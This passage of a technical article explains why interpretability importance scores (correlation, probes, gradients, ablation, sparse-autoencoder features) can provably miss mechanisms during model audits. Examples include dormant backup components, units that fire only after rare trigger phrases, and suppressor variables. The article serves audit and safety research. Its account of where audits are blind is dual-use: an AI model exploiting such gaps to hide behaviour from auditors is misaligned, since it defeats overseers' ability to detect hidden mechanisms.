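# Provable blind spots of interpretability scores, and how to find them before an audit

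## What an importance score measures, and what it means for it to be blind

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs, and much of it relies on importance scores. An importance score is a number that a method assigns to one of a model's input features or internal parts to express how much it matters for an output. Scientists use these scores to choose which genes to perturb in a follow-up experiment. Auditors use them to check a model for problems, such as reliance on the watermark of an X-ray image or a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase.

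Audits rely heavily on low scores. An auditor computes scores on a chosen set of inputs, called the audit distribution, and reports that the mechanism is absent if nothing suspicious scores high. A mechanism here is any dependence of the output on a feature or an internal part, including one that appears only on some inputs. Proofs show that, for several classes of score, inferring absence from low scores can fail, because some mechanisms score zero, or exactly the same as a harmless alternative, however many inputs the auditor collects.

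### Networks, components and the families of score

A neural network is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_p)$ into an output. It does so in stages, called layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. A network with two inputs and a single internal unit, or neuron, is enough to show the parts:

$$h=\max(0,\;x_1-2x_2),\qquad f(x)=3h.$$

On the input $(4,1)$, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 6. On the input $(1,1)$, the quantity $x_1-2x_2$ is negative, so the activation and the output are both zero.

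Large language models have the same structure on a much larger scale. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to find and change the working parts of such models, lists the parts researchers usually single out. They include neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. They also include the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set. Any part that an auditor can score or change separately counts as a component.

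The gradient lists the output's slope for each input or activation, which is how fast the output changes per unit of change in that value while the others stay fixed. In the small network at $(4,1)$, the slope is 3 for $x_1$ and $-6$ for $x_2$. At $(1,1)$ both slopes are zero, because the neuron is off and a small change in the inputs does not switch it on.

An intervention overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the computation run on. If $o$ is the component, $\tilde o$ the value forced on it and $F$ the output of interest, the effect is

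$$\Delta F(o)=F(\mathrm{do}(o\leftarrow\tilde o))-F(o).$$

Setting the neuron to zero at $(4,1)$ lowers the output from 6 to 0. This is an example of ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average. Activation patching instead replaces it with the value it takes on another input. Each intervention requires its own run of the model, so testing millions of candidates takes a lot of compute, and auditors often use scores that require less.

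Those scores fall into three main families. Activation-based scores measure how large a component's activation is, how often it is non-zero, or how closely it correlates with some behaviour. Gradient-based scores use the slopes, sometimes multiplied by the activation, to estimate what an intervention would do. Variance-based scores assign each feature a share of the variation across many inputs. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sobol index, which splits a prediction function into effects of single features and of their interactions and measures the variance of each. *ICON decomposition* (2026) applies a related idea inside the network, scoring concepts by their share of the variance of a layer's activations.

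### Several ways of not mattering

A score of zero is supposed to mean that the thing being scored does not matter, but "does not matter" has more than one meaning. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, state the exact condition under which a feature is irrelevant in each sense. Let $X_j$ be the feature, $X_{-j}$ all the other features, and $Y$ the outcome. When we study a model, $Y$ can be the model's own output.

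In the functional sense, which depends only on the function $f$, feature $j$ is globally irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other features satisfies $f(x)=g(x_{-j})$ for every possible $x$. Weaker, local versions require only that $f$ be flat in $x_j$ in a neighbourhood of one input, or that its slope in $x_j$ be zero at that input. The small network above is flat in both features around $(1,1)$ but depends on both elsewhere.

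The statistical senses of irrelevance depend on the data distribution. A feature $X_j$ is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of $Y$, or equivalently, if their mutual information $I(X_j;Y)$ is zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The feature is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about $Y$ once the other features $X_{-j}$ are known, so that $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$.

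In terms of predictive risk, a feature $X_j$ is irrelevant if $R^*_{-j} = R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest expected loss that a class of predictors can reach with all features and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without $X_j$. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on the loss function and the class of predictors. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of $Y$ given the features, so a feature that changes only the spread of $Y$ counts as irrelevant. The class matters when, for example, $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_1^2$, because $X_2$ adds no information to $X_1$, yet dropping it raises the lowest expected loss that linear predictors can reach.

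The causal sense compares interventions. A feature is irrelevant if forcing it to any value leaves the distribution of $Y$ the same.

Two small examples show how these senses differ. In the first, which Raskutti and colleagues use, $X_1$ is a standard normal variable, $X_2$ is an exact copy of it, and $Y=\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$. In the second, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins and $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads (XOR). The table shows whether $X_1$ is important in each sense for both examples. The risk row assumes a class of predictors rich enough to contain the true rule.

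| Sense | $X_j$ is irrelevant when | Copied feature | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (global) | $f(x)=g(x_{-j})$ for all $x$ | relevant | relevant |
| Marginal | $I(X_j;Y)=0$ | relevant | irrelevant |
| Conditional | $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$ | irrelevant | relevant |
| Predictive risk | $R^*_{-j}=R^*$ | irrelevant | relevant |
| Causal | $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=a))=P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=b))$ for all $a,b$ | relevant | irrelevant |

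With the copied feature, $X_2$ alone determines $Y$, so $X_1$ adds no information. The function still depends on $X_1$, since $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=1$. The conditional sense misses this dependence because the data never contain the input $(2,0)$. Raskutti and colleagues show that the conditional and functional senses agree, over the values that the data cover, when $Y$ is an exact and suitably smooth function of the features and $X_j$ still varies freely once the others are fixed, which an exact copy does not.

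In XOR, by contrast, one coin by itself carries no information about $Y$, and forcing it to heads still leaves $Y$ at 1 half the time. The definition of causal irrelevance averages over the other coin, so it counts the first coin as irrelevant. An intervention that measures only the average outcome can therefore miss a mechanism that works purely through an interaction. Only the global functional sense gives the right answer in both examples, and it is also closest to what people usually mean when they say that a model "doesn't use" something. It is hard to establish because it covers inputs that nobody has collected.

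Ewald and colleagues point out that no feature-importance score gives insight into more than one type of association at once. In a fairness audit, whether a model passes depends on which sense of irrelevance the audit uses. Raskutti and colleagues observe that demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute, is marginal irrelevance of that attribute, while counterfactual fairness is causal irrelevance. The same lending model can satisfy one and violate the other.

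Conditioning can also hide important components inside a network. If $X$ affects $Y$ only through $M$, then $X$ is conditionally irrelevant to $Y$ given $M$, even though it drives $Y$. Layers form such chains. Once the full state of a later layer is known, every component before it is statistically redundant, so an auditor who conditioned on that state would conclude that none of them matters.

### What a zero proves

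A method has a one-way null guarantee if a theorem shows that every irrelevant feature scores zero. A non-zero score then proves that the feature is relevant, which is enough to support a claim of discovery. Relevant features may also score zero, so a zero score doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Exact identification is the stronger property that the score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant in the stated sense.

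Independent variables always have zero correlation, so correlation has the one-way guarantee for marginal irrelevance. But zero correlation doesn't imply independence. If $X$ is normal with mean zero and $Y=X^2$, then $X$ determines $Y$ completely, yet their correlation is zero because the rising and falling halves of the parabola cancel. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it identifies marginal irrelevance exactly. It would still give zero to either coin in the XOR example, because each coin alone is independent of the output even though the two together determine it.

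The usefulness of the label "exact" therefore depends on how irrelevance is defined. Partial dependence, for example, plots the average prediction as one feature varies. For $f(x_j,x_k)=x_jx_k$, with the two features independent and $X_k$ averaging zero, the plot for $x_j$ is flat even though $f$ uses $x_j$. Raskutti and colleagues still correctly class the method as exact, because they define irrelevance for this method as flatness of the averaged curve. An "exact" label in this sense doesn't help someone determine whether $f$ uses $x_j$.

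*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes exactness as a requirement for any importance measure. Its "minimal axiom" requires a measure to be zero if and only if the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given all the others. This rule is attractive for choosing variables in a scientific study, but less so for auditing a network. In the copied-feature example, both $X_1$ and $X_2$ would have to score zero, although between them they produce the entire output. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, which is a standard assumption in statistics but a doubtful one for activations that a network computes from one another.

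An auditor who reads zero as "absent" therefore needs both exact identification and a sense of irrelevance that matches the mechanism under investigation. People often proceed without either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical-trial design in which researchers concluded from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The score they used does not in general support that inference.

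### Blind spots

The failures so far have a common form, and it is easiest to handle as a statement about pairs. Let $S(f,P)$ be the score that a method gives to a feature or component of model $f$ on audit distribution $P$. A blind spot of the method is a pair of models $f$ and $f'$ such that the mechanism of interest is present in one and absent from the other, and yet

$$S(f,P)=S(f',P).$$

The shared score need not be zero. Whatever its value, an auditor who relies on it alone must treat the two models alike. If the auditor's rule raises an alarm with probability $q$ at that score, then $q$ is both the chance of catching the mechanism in one model and the chance of a false alarm on the other, so on this pair the auditor does no better than someone who never looked at the models.

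The copied feature already contains a whole family of blind spots. For any number $c$, define

$$f_c(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+c\,(x_1-x_2).$$

In the data $x_1=x_2$, so the last term vanishes and all these functions give identical outputs. The function is $x_2$ when $c=-\tfrac12$ and $x_1$ when $c=\tfrac12$. A score computed from the observed features and outputs takes the same value for every $c$, even though the effect of raising $x_1$ by one unit is $\tfrac12+c$, which can be any number.

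Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove the general version for activations inside language models. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. They add a term $\zeta^\top(x-x_1)$ to the model's response function $F$, where $x_1$ is now one of the observed activations and $\zeta$ is a direction perpendicular to $V$. The new function agrees with $F$ on everything observed, but interventions that leave $V$ have different effects. If an intervention's average edit lies outside $V$, the observations are compatible with every possible value of the intervention's first-order effect. The theorem assumes that the added term is an admissible alternative, so it would not apply to someone who could rule out such responses in advance, for example from knowledge of the weights.

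A blind spot belongs to a method, and a different method may have no trouble with the same pair. The slope of $f_c$ with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12+c$, so a single gradient separates what no amount of watching could. Gradients have blind spots of their own. Take a component $p$ that equals 1 on every audit input and a backup $b$ that also equals 1, and compare the outputs

$$y=p+(1-p)\,b\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=p.$$

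In the first model, $b$ takes over when $p$ fails, but in the second it is idle. On the audit inputs, $b$ has the same activation and a slope $1-p$ of zero in both models, and ablating it changes nothing in either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and they call this a "blind spot". Removing $p$ before ablating $b$ exposes the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues show that uncountably many such pairs exist for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular ways of dividing an output among input features.

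### Why more data does not help

Statisticians and economists encountered this problem long before anyone audited neural networks. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the word "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the problems caused by finite samples from the limits on what can be inferred "even from an infinite number of observations". *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) formalizes this distinction. Let $\varphi$ be everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. A quantity is identified if $\varphi$, together with the model's assumptions, determines it uniquely. If it is not identified, it has no consistent estimator, meaning that no procedure converges to the right value as data accumulate.

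In a blind spot, the two models have the same $S(f,P)$, the value that the score would take with unlimited data from $P$. Collecting more inputs from $P$ only makes the estimate of this shared value more precise, so it doesn't help the score distinguish the models. In the copied-feature example, every additional observation still lies on the line $x_1=x_2$.

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activation differences can span at most ten dimensions. They found that nearly all of a typical steering edit (a deliberate push along a feature's direction) lay outside that span. Some of this gap comes from having so few prompts, and more prompts would narrow it. The blind spot is only the part that would remain even with every prompt the audit distribution could supply.

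Removing it takes a different kind of evidence, either inputs from a wider distribution or another type of measurement. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will never reveal which is magnetised, however carefully or often one does it, but testing them with a magnet will.

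A blind spot differs from both noise and a badly set threshold. If two models have true scores of 0.04 and 0.01, a small sample may fail to distinguish them, but a larger one will. An auditor who ignores everything below 0.05 will pass both models, but a cut-off of 0.02 would separate them. In a blind spot, both true scores are 0.04, so neither a larger sample nor a different threshold can separate the models.

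In a false positive, a method scores something that does not matter as though it did. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two features correlated at 0.6, only one of which enters the true formula. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features, assign importance to both, because the unused feature helps predict the outcome whenever the used one is missing from the subset. An auditor can follow up a false positive by, for example, changing the suspect feature and watching the output. In a false negative, the method scores a mechanism that matters as unimportant, so the auditor has no such lead. One blind spot can produce either error. In the family $f_c$, the correlation between $x_1$ and the output is 1 whether the model uses $x_1$ or ignores it. A rule that flags high correlations therefore raises a false alarm on the function $x_2$,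 and a rule lax enough to clear that function also clears the function $x_1$.

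## Scores computed from activations alone

The least demanding way to look for a mechanism inside a network is to record what its components do while it runs. An auditor gives the model a few thousand ordinary prompts, stores every component's activation, and notes how the model behaved on each prompt, such as whether it refused a request or what probability it assigned to the right answer. This produces a table with one row per prompt and one column per component, and all further analysis is statistics on that table.

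The simplest ranking goes by the size or frequency of the activations. The other common rankings relate the activation $h$ to the behaviour $Y$. An auditor can take their correlation, or the difference between the average activation on prompts with the behaviour and on prompts without it. A third option is to fit a linear probe, which is a regression that predicts $Y$ from activations, and rank components by their coefficients. For a component taken by itself, these are one quantity in different units:

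$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_Y},\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)}{\sigma_h^2},\qquad \bar h_{1}-\bar h_{0}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)}{q(1-q)},$$

where $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation and, in the last formula, $Y$ is a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs on a share $q$ of prompts. A component whose covariance with the behaviour is zero therefore scores zero on all three.

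Many current rankings are of sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. With $d_1,\dots,d_m$ for the learned directions, the autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ by $\hat x$:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c)\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to make $\hat x$ close to $x$. The number $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. Subtracting $z_jd_j$ from $x$ ablates the feature, and adding a multiple of $d_j$ to $x$ steers with it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders of this kind on GPT-2, which has 768 activations at each position. They used 3,072 directions, with at most 64 active at once.

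### Why the recordings do not determine an effect

People usually rank features in order to intervene on them, or to claim that some feature drives a behaviour. The theorem that Guo and colleagues prove, which the previous section stated, rules out reading such effects off the recordings alone. Its proof is short. Let $H$ be the recorded activation, $F$ the computation that turns it into an output, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit that an intervention adds to $H$. The quantity they want is the intervention's first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

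$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The proof assumes that $F$ is smooth and grows no faster than a polynomial, and that the edits and gradients have finite average squares. It also assumes that the behaviour $Y$ is the model's output, up to rescaling and noise that averages to zero at every activation. The most important assumption is that if a function counts as a possible alternative to $F$, so does that function plus any linear term.

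The alternative function is the one given earlier,

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1),$$

with $x_1$ an observed activation and $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, the span of the differences between observed activations.

1. If $x$ is an observed activation, then $x-x_1$ lies in $V$, so $\zeta^\top(x-x_1)=0$ and $F_\zeta(x)=F(x)$. The table of activations and behaviours is the same under both functions, and so is every score computed from it.
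2. The gradient of $F_\zeta$ is $\nabla F+\zeta$ everywhere. If $\bar u=\mathbb E[\Delta(H)]$ is the average edit, the first-order effect becomes $\alpha(\Delta)+\bar u^\top\zeta$. The full effect of the intervention shifts by the same amount, because the added term is linear.
3. Suppose $\bar u$ does not lie entirely in $V$, and let $\bar u_\perp\neq0$ be the part perpendicular to $V$. Choosing $\zeta=t\,\bar u_\perp$ shifts the effect by $t\,\lVert\bar u_\perp\rVert^2$. As $t$ runs over all real numbers, so does the effect.

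With two components the construction is easy to check by hand. Say $h_2$ equals 1 on every prompt in the data while $h_1$ varies, and compare

$$F=h_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad F'=h_1+5(h_2-1).$$

On the data, the bracket is zero and the two models' outputs agree. In both models, the average size of $h_2$ is 1 and its covariance with the output is zero because $h_2$ is constant. Setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change the first model's output but lowers the second's by 5. Replacing the 5 with another number can give this effect any value.

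Audits built from templates contain many components that never vary. If every prompt begins with "The capital of", a model that processes text from left to right has the same activations at those words in every prompt. No ranking computed from such prompts can show what an edit at those positions would do.

The construction fails if the activations fill a whole region of the space, because then no nonzero direction is perpendicular to $V$. Assuming that $F$ has low curvature does not prevent the construction, because the linear term it adds has no curvature. The theorem does not apply to an auditor who computes gradients from the weights, but many researchers look only at the recorded activations.

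### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

Even when the recordings would in principle settle the matter, a particular score may extract the wrong number from them. Guo and colleagues work this out exactly for linear probes. Suppose the probe uses a single quantity $S=a^\top H$, such as one feature's activation at the last word of the prompt, and has slope $\beta=\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. An edit that moves $S$ by $a^\top\bar u$ on average should then change the output by $\rho=\beta\,a^\top\bar u$. Write $\gamma=\mathbb E[\nabla F(H)]$ for the average gradient, and let

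$$v=(a^\top\bar u)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

be the pattern of activation that accompanies a change of that size in $S$ across natural prompts. Adding and subtracting $v^\top\gamma$ and $\bar u^\top\gamma$ gives

$$\rho-\alpha=\underbrace{(\rho-v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}}+\underbrace{(v-\bar u)^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\Delta(H)-\bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H)-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}} .$$

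Each source of error has a small example in which it is the only one present.

| Source of error | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $-1$ or $1$, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | $1$ | $3$ |
| Omitted variable | two copies, $x_1=x_2$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| Edit–gradient covariance | $0$ or $2$, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | $-\tfrac12$ | $-1$ |

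The Stein residual comes from curvature. A straight line through the two observed points of $x^3$ has slope 1, whereas the curve has slope 3 at both. The residual vanishes if the output is linear in the activations or if the activations follow a nondegenerate normal distribution, but sparse features are far from normal. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe attributes to $x_1$ an effect that comes from its companion $x_2$.

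The covariance term matters for ablation because the size of the edit differs from prompt to prompt. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so its covariance term is zero. In the last row, zeroing removes the most on the prompts where the output is most sensitive. The first-order effect, which serves as the yardstick, is wrong in this row because it follows the tangent of a curve. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by $\tfrac12$ on average, as the probe predicted. The probe is right here because 0 is one of the observed values.

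The same identity implies a more drastic failure when a feature is active in the middle of the prompt but never at the last word. A probe fitted at the last word then predicts that ablating the feature does nothing, however large the true effect is.

### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each paired with a published sparse autoencoder at one layer. These models are small by current standards. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including naming capitals, completing antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, a probe mostly picks up differences between answers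 and prompt lengths. These differences made up a median of 63 to 82% of the pooled coefficient.

For features chosen by FDFI, an importance method that allows for dependence among features, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3 to 5% of the probe coefficient. Features were then ablated one at a time. Among ablations that changed the output, predictions from each prompt's own gradient had the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe's predictions.

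The figure is so far below one half mostly because the study counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last word. The low figure therefore doesn't show that probes point backwards. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to activations averaged over all positions, this problem affected at most 2% of cases. The sign of the averaged probes still disagreed with that of the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, and the rate was close to one half on the two Gemma models. Averaging therefore fixes the blindness to unread positions but not the remaining sign disagreements.

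Their example uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first raises this to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first edit is four times as large. The gradient closely predicted both changes. The researchers picked this case afterwards, under a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

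A broader comparison tested which method finds the sets of features that matter most. Ablating a set selected by first-order effect changed held-out outputs more than ablating a set selected by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. It changed them more than ablating a set selected by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty across tasks was too large to tell which of these two methods is better.

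Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They trained their analysis on a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is instructed to answer falsely. They ranked sparse autoencoder features once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. Twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

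When Tiwari and colleagues derived the rankings on one half of the data and ablated on the other, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The alignment ranking ignores how strongly each feature fires. When they took firing strength into account, the selected features flipped 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. Activations therefore carry some, but not all, of the information about what matters.

### Suppressor variables

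Correlation can miss a component that varies a great deal and that the model uses on every input. Let $s$ be a signal and $n$ an independent disturbance, both with variance 1, and let

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=s .$$

The model subtracts the disturbance $n$ and recovers the signal $s$ perfectly. But $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(n,s)=0$, so the second component, $x_2$, scores zero on correlation, class-mean difference, or a probe trained on it alone. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to $s+n$, and half of that output's variance comes from the disturbance.

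In a model that ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$, the correlation between $x_2$ and the output is about 0.71. Correlation therefore gives the component a higher score in this model than in the model that uses it, where the score is zero.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. The literature goes back to Horst and colleagues (1941) and Conger (1974), though its definitions do not all agree. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical case. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose better, even though sex alone does not predict the disease.

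Wilming and colleagues want to avoid the opposite of the auditor's mistake. A clinician who sees that the model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. Wilming and colleagues therefore count a method as wrong when it gives a suppressor any importance, and they recommend scores based on the covariance between each feature and the output, which are zero for a suppressor.

Much recent work shares this aim. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to non-linear models by converting the weights of a local linear approximation into such patterns. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing correlations from the data first reduces the influence of suppressors on explanations.

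Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge instead. In their example a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

with $C$ the grams of carbohydrate eaten, $Y=1$ for diabetes and $U$ noise. A reading of 129 is what one would expect from a diabetic who ate 10 grams and equally from a healthy patient who ate 110, so a good model has to use $C$. Ordinary Shapley values report that a heavy breakfast goes with a lower chance of diabetes. The corrected values give breakfast no importance.

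That is the right answer to a question about diabetes, but an auditor asking what the model relies on needs to know that it relies on breakfast. A patient who misreports breakfast will get a wrong diagnosis. A correction that removes false positives for the scientist therefore creates false negatives for the auditor, because $C$ is marginally irrelevant to the disease but functionally relevant to the model, as defined earlier.

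Scores that do credit suppressors are ambiguous in a different way. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark that carries no information about the right answer but helps the model cancel noise in the image. It points out that feature attributions alone cannot distinguish a model that uses the watermark this way from one that has learned to use it as a shortcut.

More data of the same kind will not raise the score of $x_2$, but analyzing both components together would. Regressing the output on both returns the coefficients 1 and $-1$ exactly. Martin and Haufe also reject scoring features one at a time, because it misses interactions like the one in the XOR example. But an auditor of a language model often has far more components than prompts, so many different sets of coefficients fit the recordings equally well. Even with unlimited prompts, a third component that always equals $s$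 would bring back the problem of the copied feature.

### Units that never fire

An activation score gives no information about a component that stays at zero throughout the audit. This is the simplest case of the earlier theorem. If $h_2=0$ on all the data, $h_1$ and $h_1+5h_2$ are indistinguishable, and $h_2$ scores zero in both.

Silent neurons are common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These neurons either cannot activate at all or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. Recorded activations cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, which matters for an audit because a neuron that responds only to a rare phrase may be the kind of thing an auditor is looking for.

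Nearly all components are inactive on any single input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored 425,984 sparse autoencoder features in one model by attribution, which here gives a non-zero score only to features whose activation differs between an original and an altered input. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features, or roughly 3 to 7%, had non-zero scores on each example. But most inactive components activate on other inputs. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) reported that fewer than 10% of non-activated neurons stayed inactive across all examples.

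A larger and more varied set of prompts will activate many silent units, and for those the problem is ordinary sampling error. A unit that fires on one prompt in a million has about a 90% chance of staying silent through 100,000 prompts, but more prompts would eventually reveal it. If a unit fires only after a phrase that the audit distribution never produces, no number of prompts from that distribution will reveal it. Reporting the units that never fired separately from those that fired but showed no association at least keeps readers from mistaking untested units for harmless ones.

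### A few enormous activations

Errors also occur at the top of rankings. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions in the text, and these values often depend little on what the text is about. These massive activations give attention heads a default place to direct attention. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the total variance in the activations.

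An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct such activations equally well in many ways. Suppose the dominant part of the activation is $(10,0)$. One feature pointing along $(1,0)$ reproduces it with an activation of 10. Two features pointing along $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ also reproduce it, with activations of about 8.3 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a large sideways error. Each feature therefore looks very important, although another training run might have produced a completely different set.

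Delisle and Tan found this pattern when they ranked features by how much damage ablating each one does. Of the 50 most important features in GPT-2, an average of 47 had no counterpart in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Their ranking uses ablation rather than activation size, so the instability is in the features themselves, and a ranking by size starts from the same unstable set. The usual quality check, variance explained, does not reveal the problem either. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

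One fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It requires training a new autoencoder, but an auditor with an existing one can instead drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. That removes under 4% of the active features and brings the recurrence rate to 77.5–96%. The two Gemma models already had stable rankings and gained little.

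Dropping features also carries a risk, because it would remove any mechanism that runs through the dominant direction from the list. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on a large share of all text. Many researchers had suspected that these features were artefacts of training, but the study concluded that they serve real functions in the model. A large or constant activation does not show whether a component matters.

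### Using activation scores to find candidates

Defenders of activation scores can argue that they take little compute, cover every component at once, and suggest where to look, even if they prove nothing. Guo and colleagues agree that the scores remain useful for finding candidates. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims the scores can support. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but needs an intervention to claim that the layer computes refusal or that editing it would change the model's behaviour.

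OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses activation scores to select features, then steering to test whether they affect behaviour. The researchers compare a model before and after training on bad advice and sort features by the change in their activation. They then steer with each of the 1,000 features whose activation fell most, to see whether restoring it brings back the good behaviour.

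This is a sound way to discover mechanisms, but an audit that relies on it can miss some. Steering will expose a feature shortlisted by mistake, but features left off the shortlist are never tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, raise this objection to their own group's earlier method, which may "miss the most causally relevant latents". They compared the 100 features with the largest activation differences with 100 chosen by a gradient-based estimate of effect, in one model that gave harmful answers and another that flattered users' beliefs. In both models, more of the gradient-based picks could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour. The activation list still contained some features that worked, which is enough if the goal is to find a cause. To report that there is no cause, an auditor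 would also have to account for the features left off the list.

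## Ablation and patching: the reference test and what it misses

An auditor can account for features left off a list by intervening on each component in turn, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes. Researchers use this as the reference test for scores that need less compute. Its blind spots are easy to overlook because each measurement is exact.

### Three ways to replace an activation

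Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation). Activation patching replaces it with the component's activation on another prompt.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers then repeat the test for other layers, positions and prompt pairs.

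Let $F$ be the output of interest, $x$ the prompt and $x'$ the reference prompt that supplies the replacement. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the contribution of component $n$ as the size of its average effect over many pairs of prompts:

$$c(n)=\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[F(x\mid\mathrm{do}(n\leftarrow n(x')))-F(x)\big]\Big|.$$

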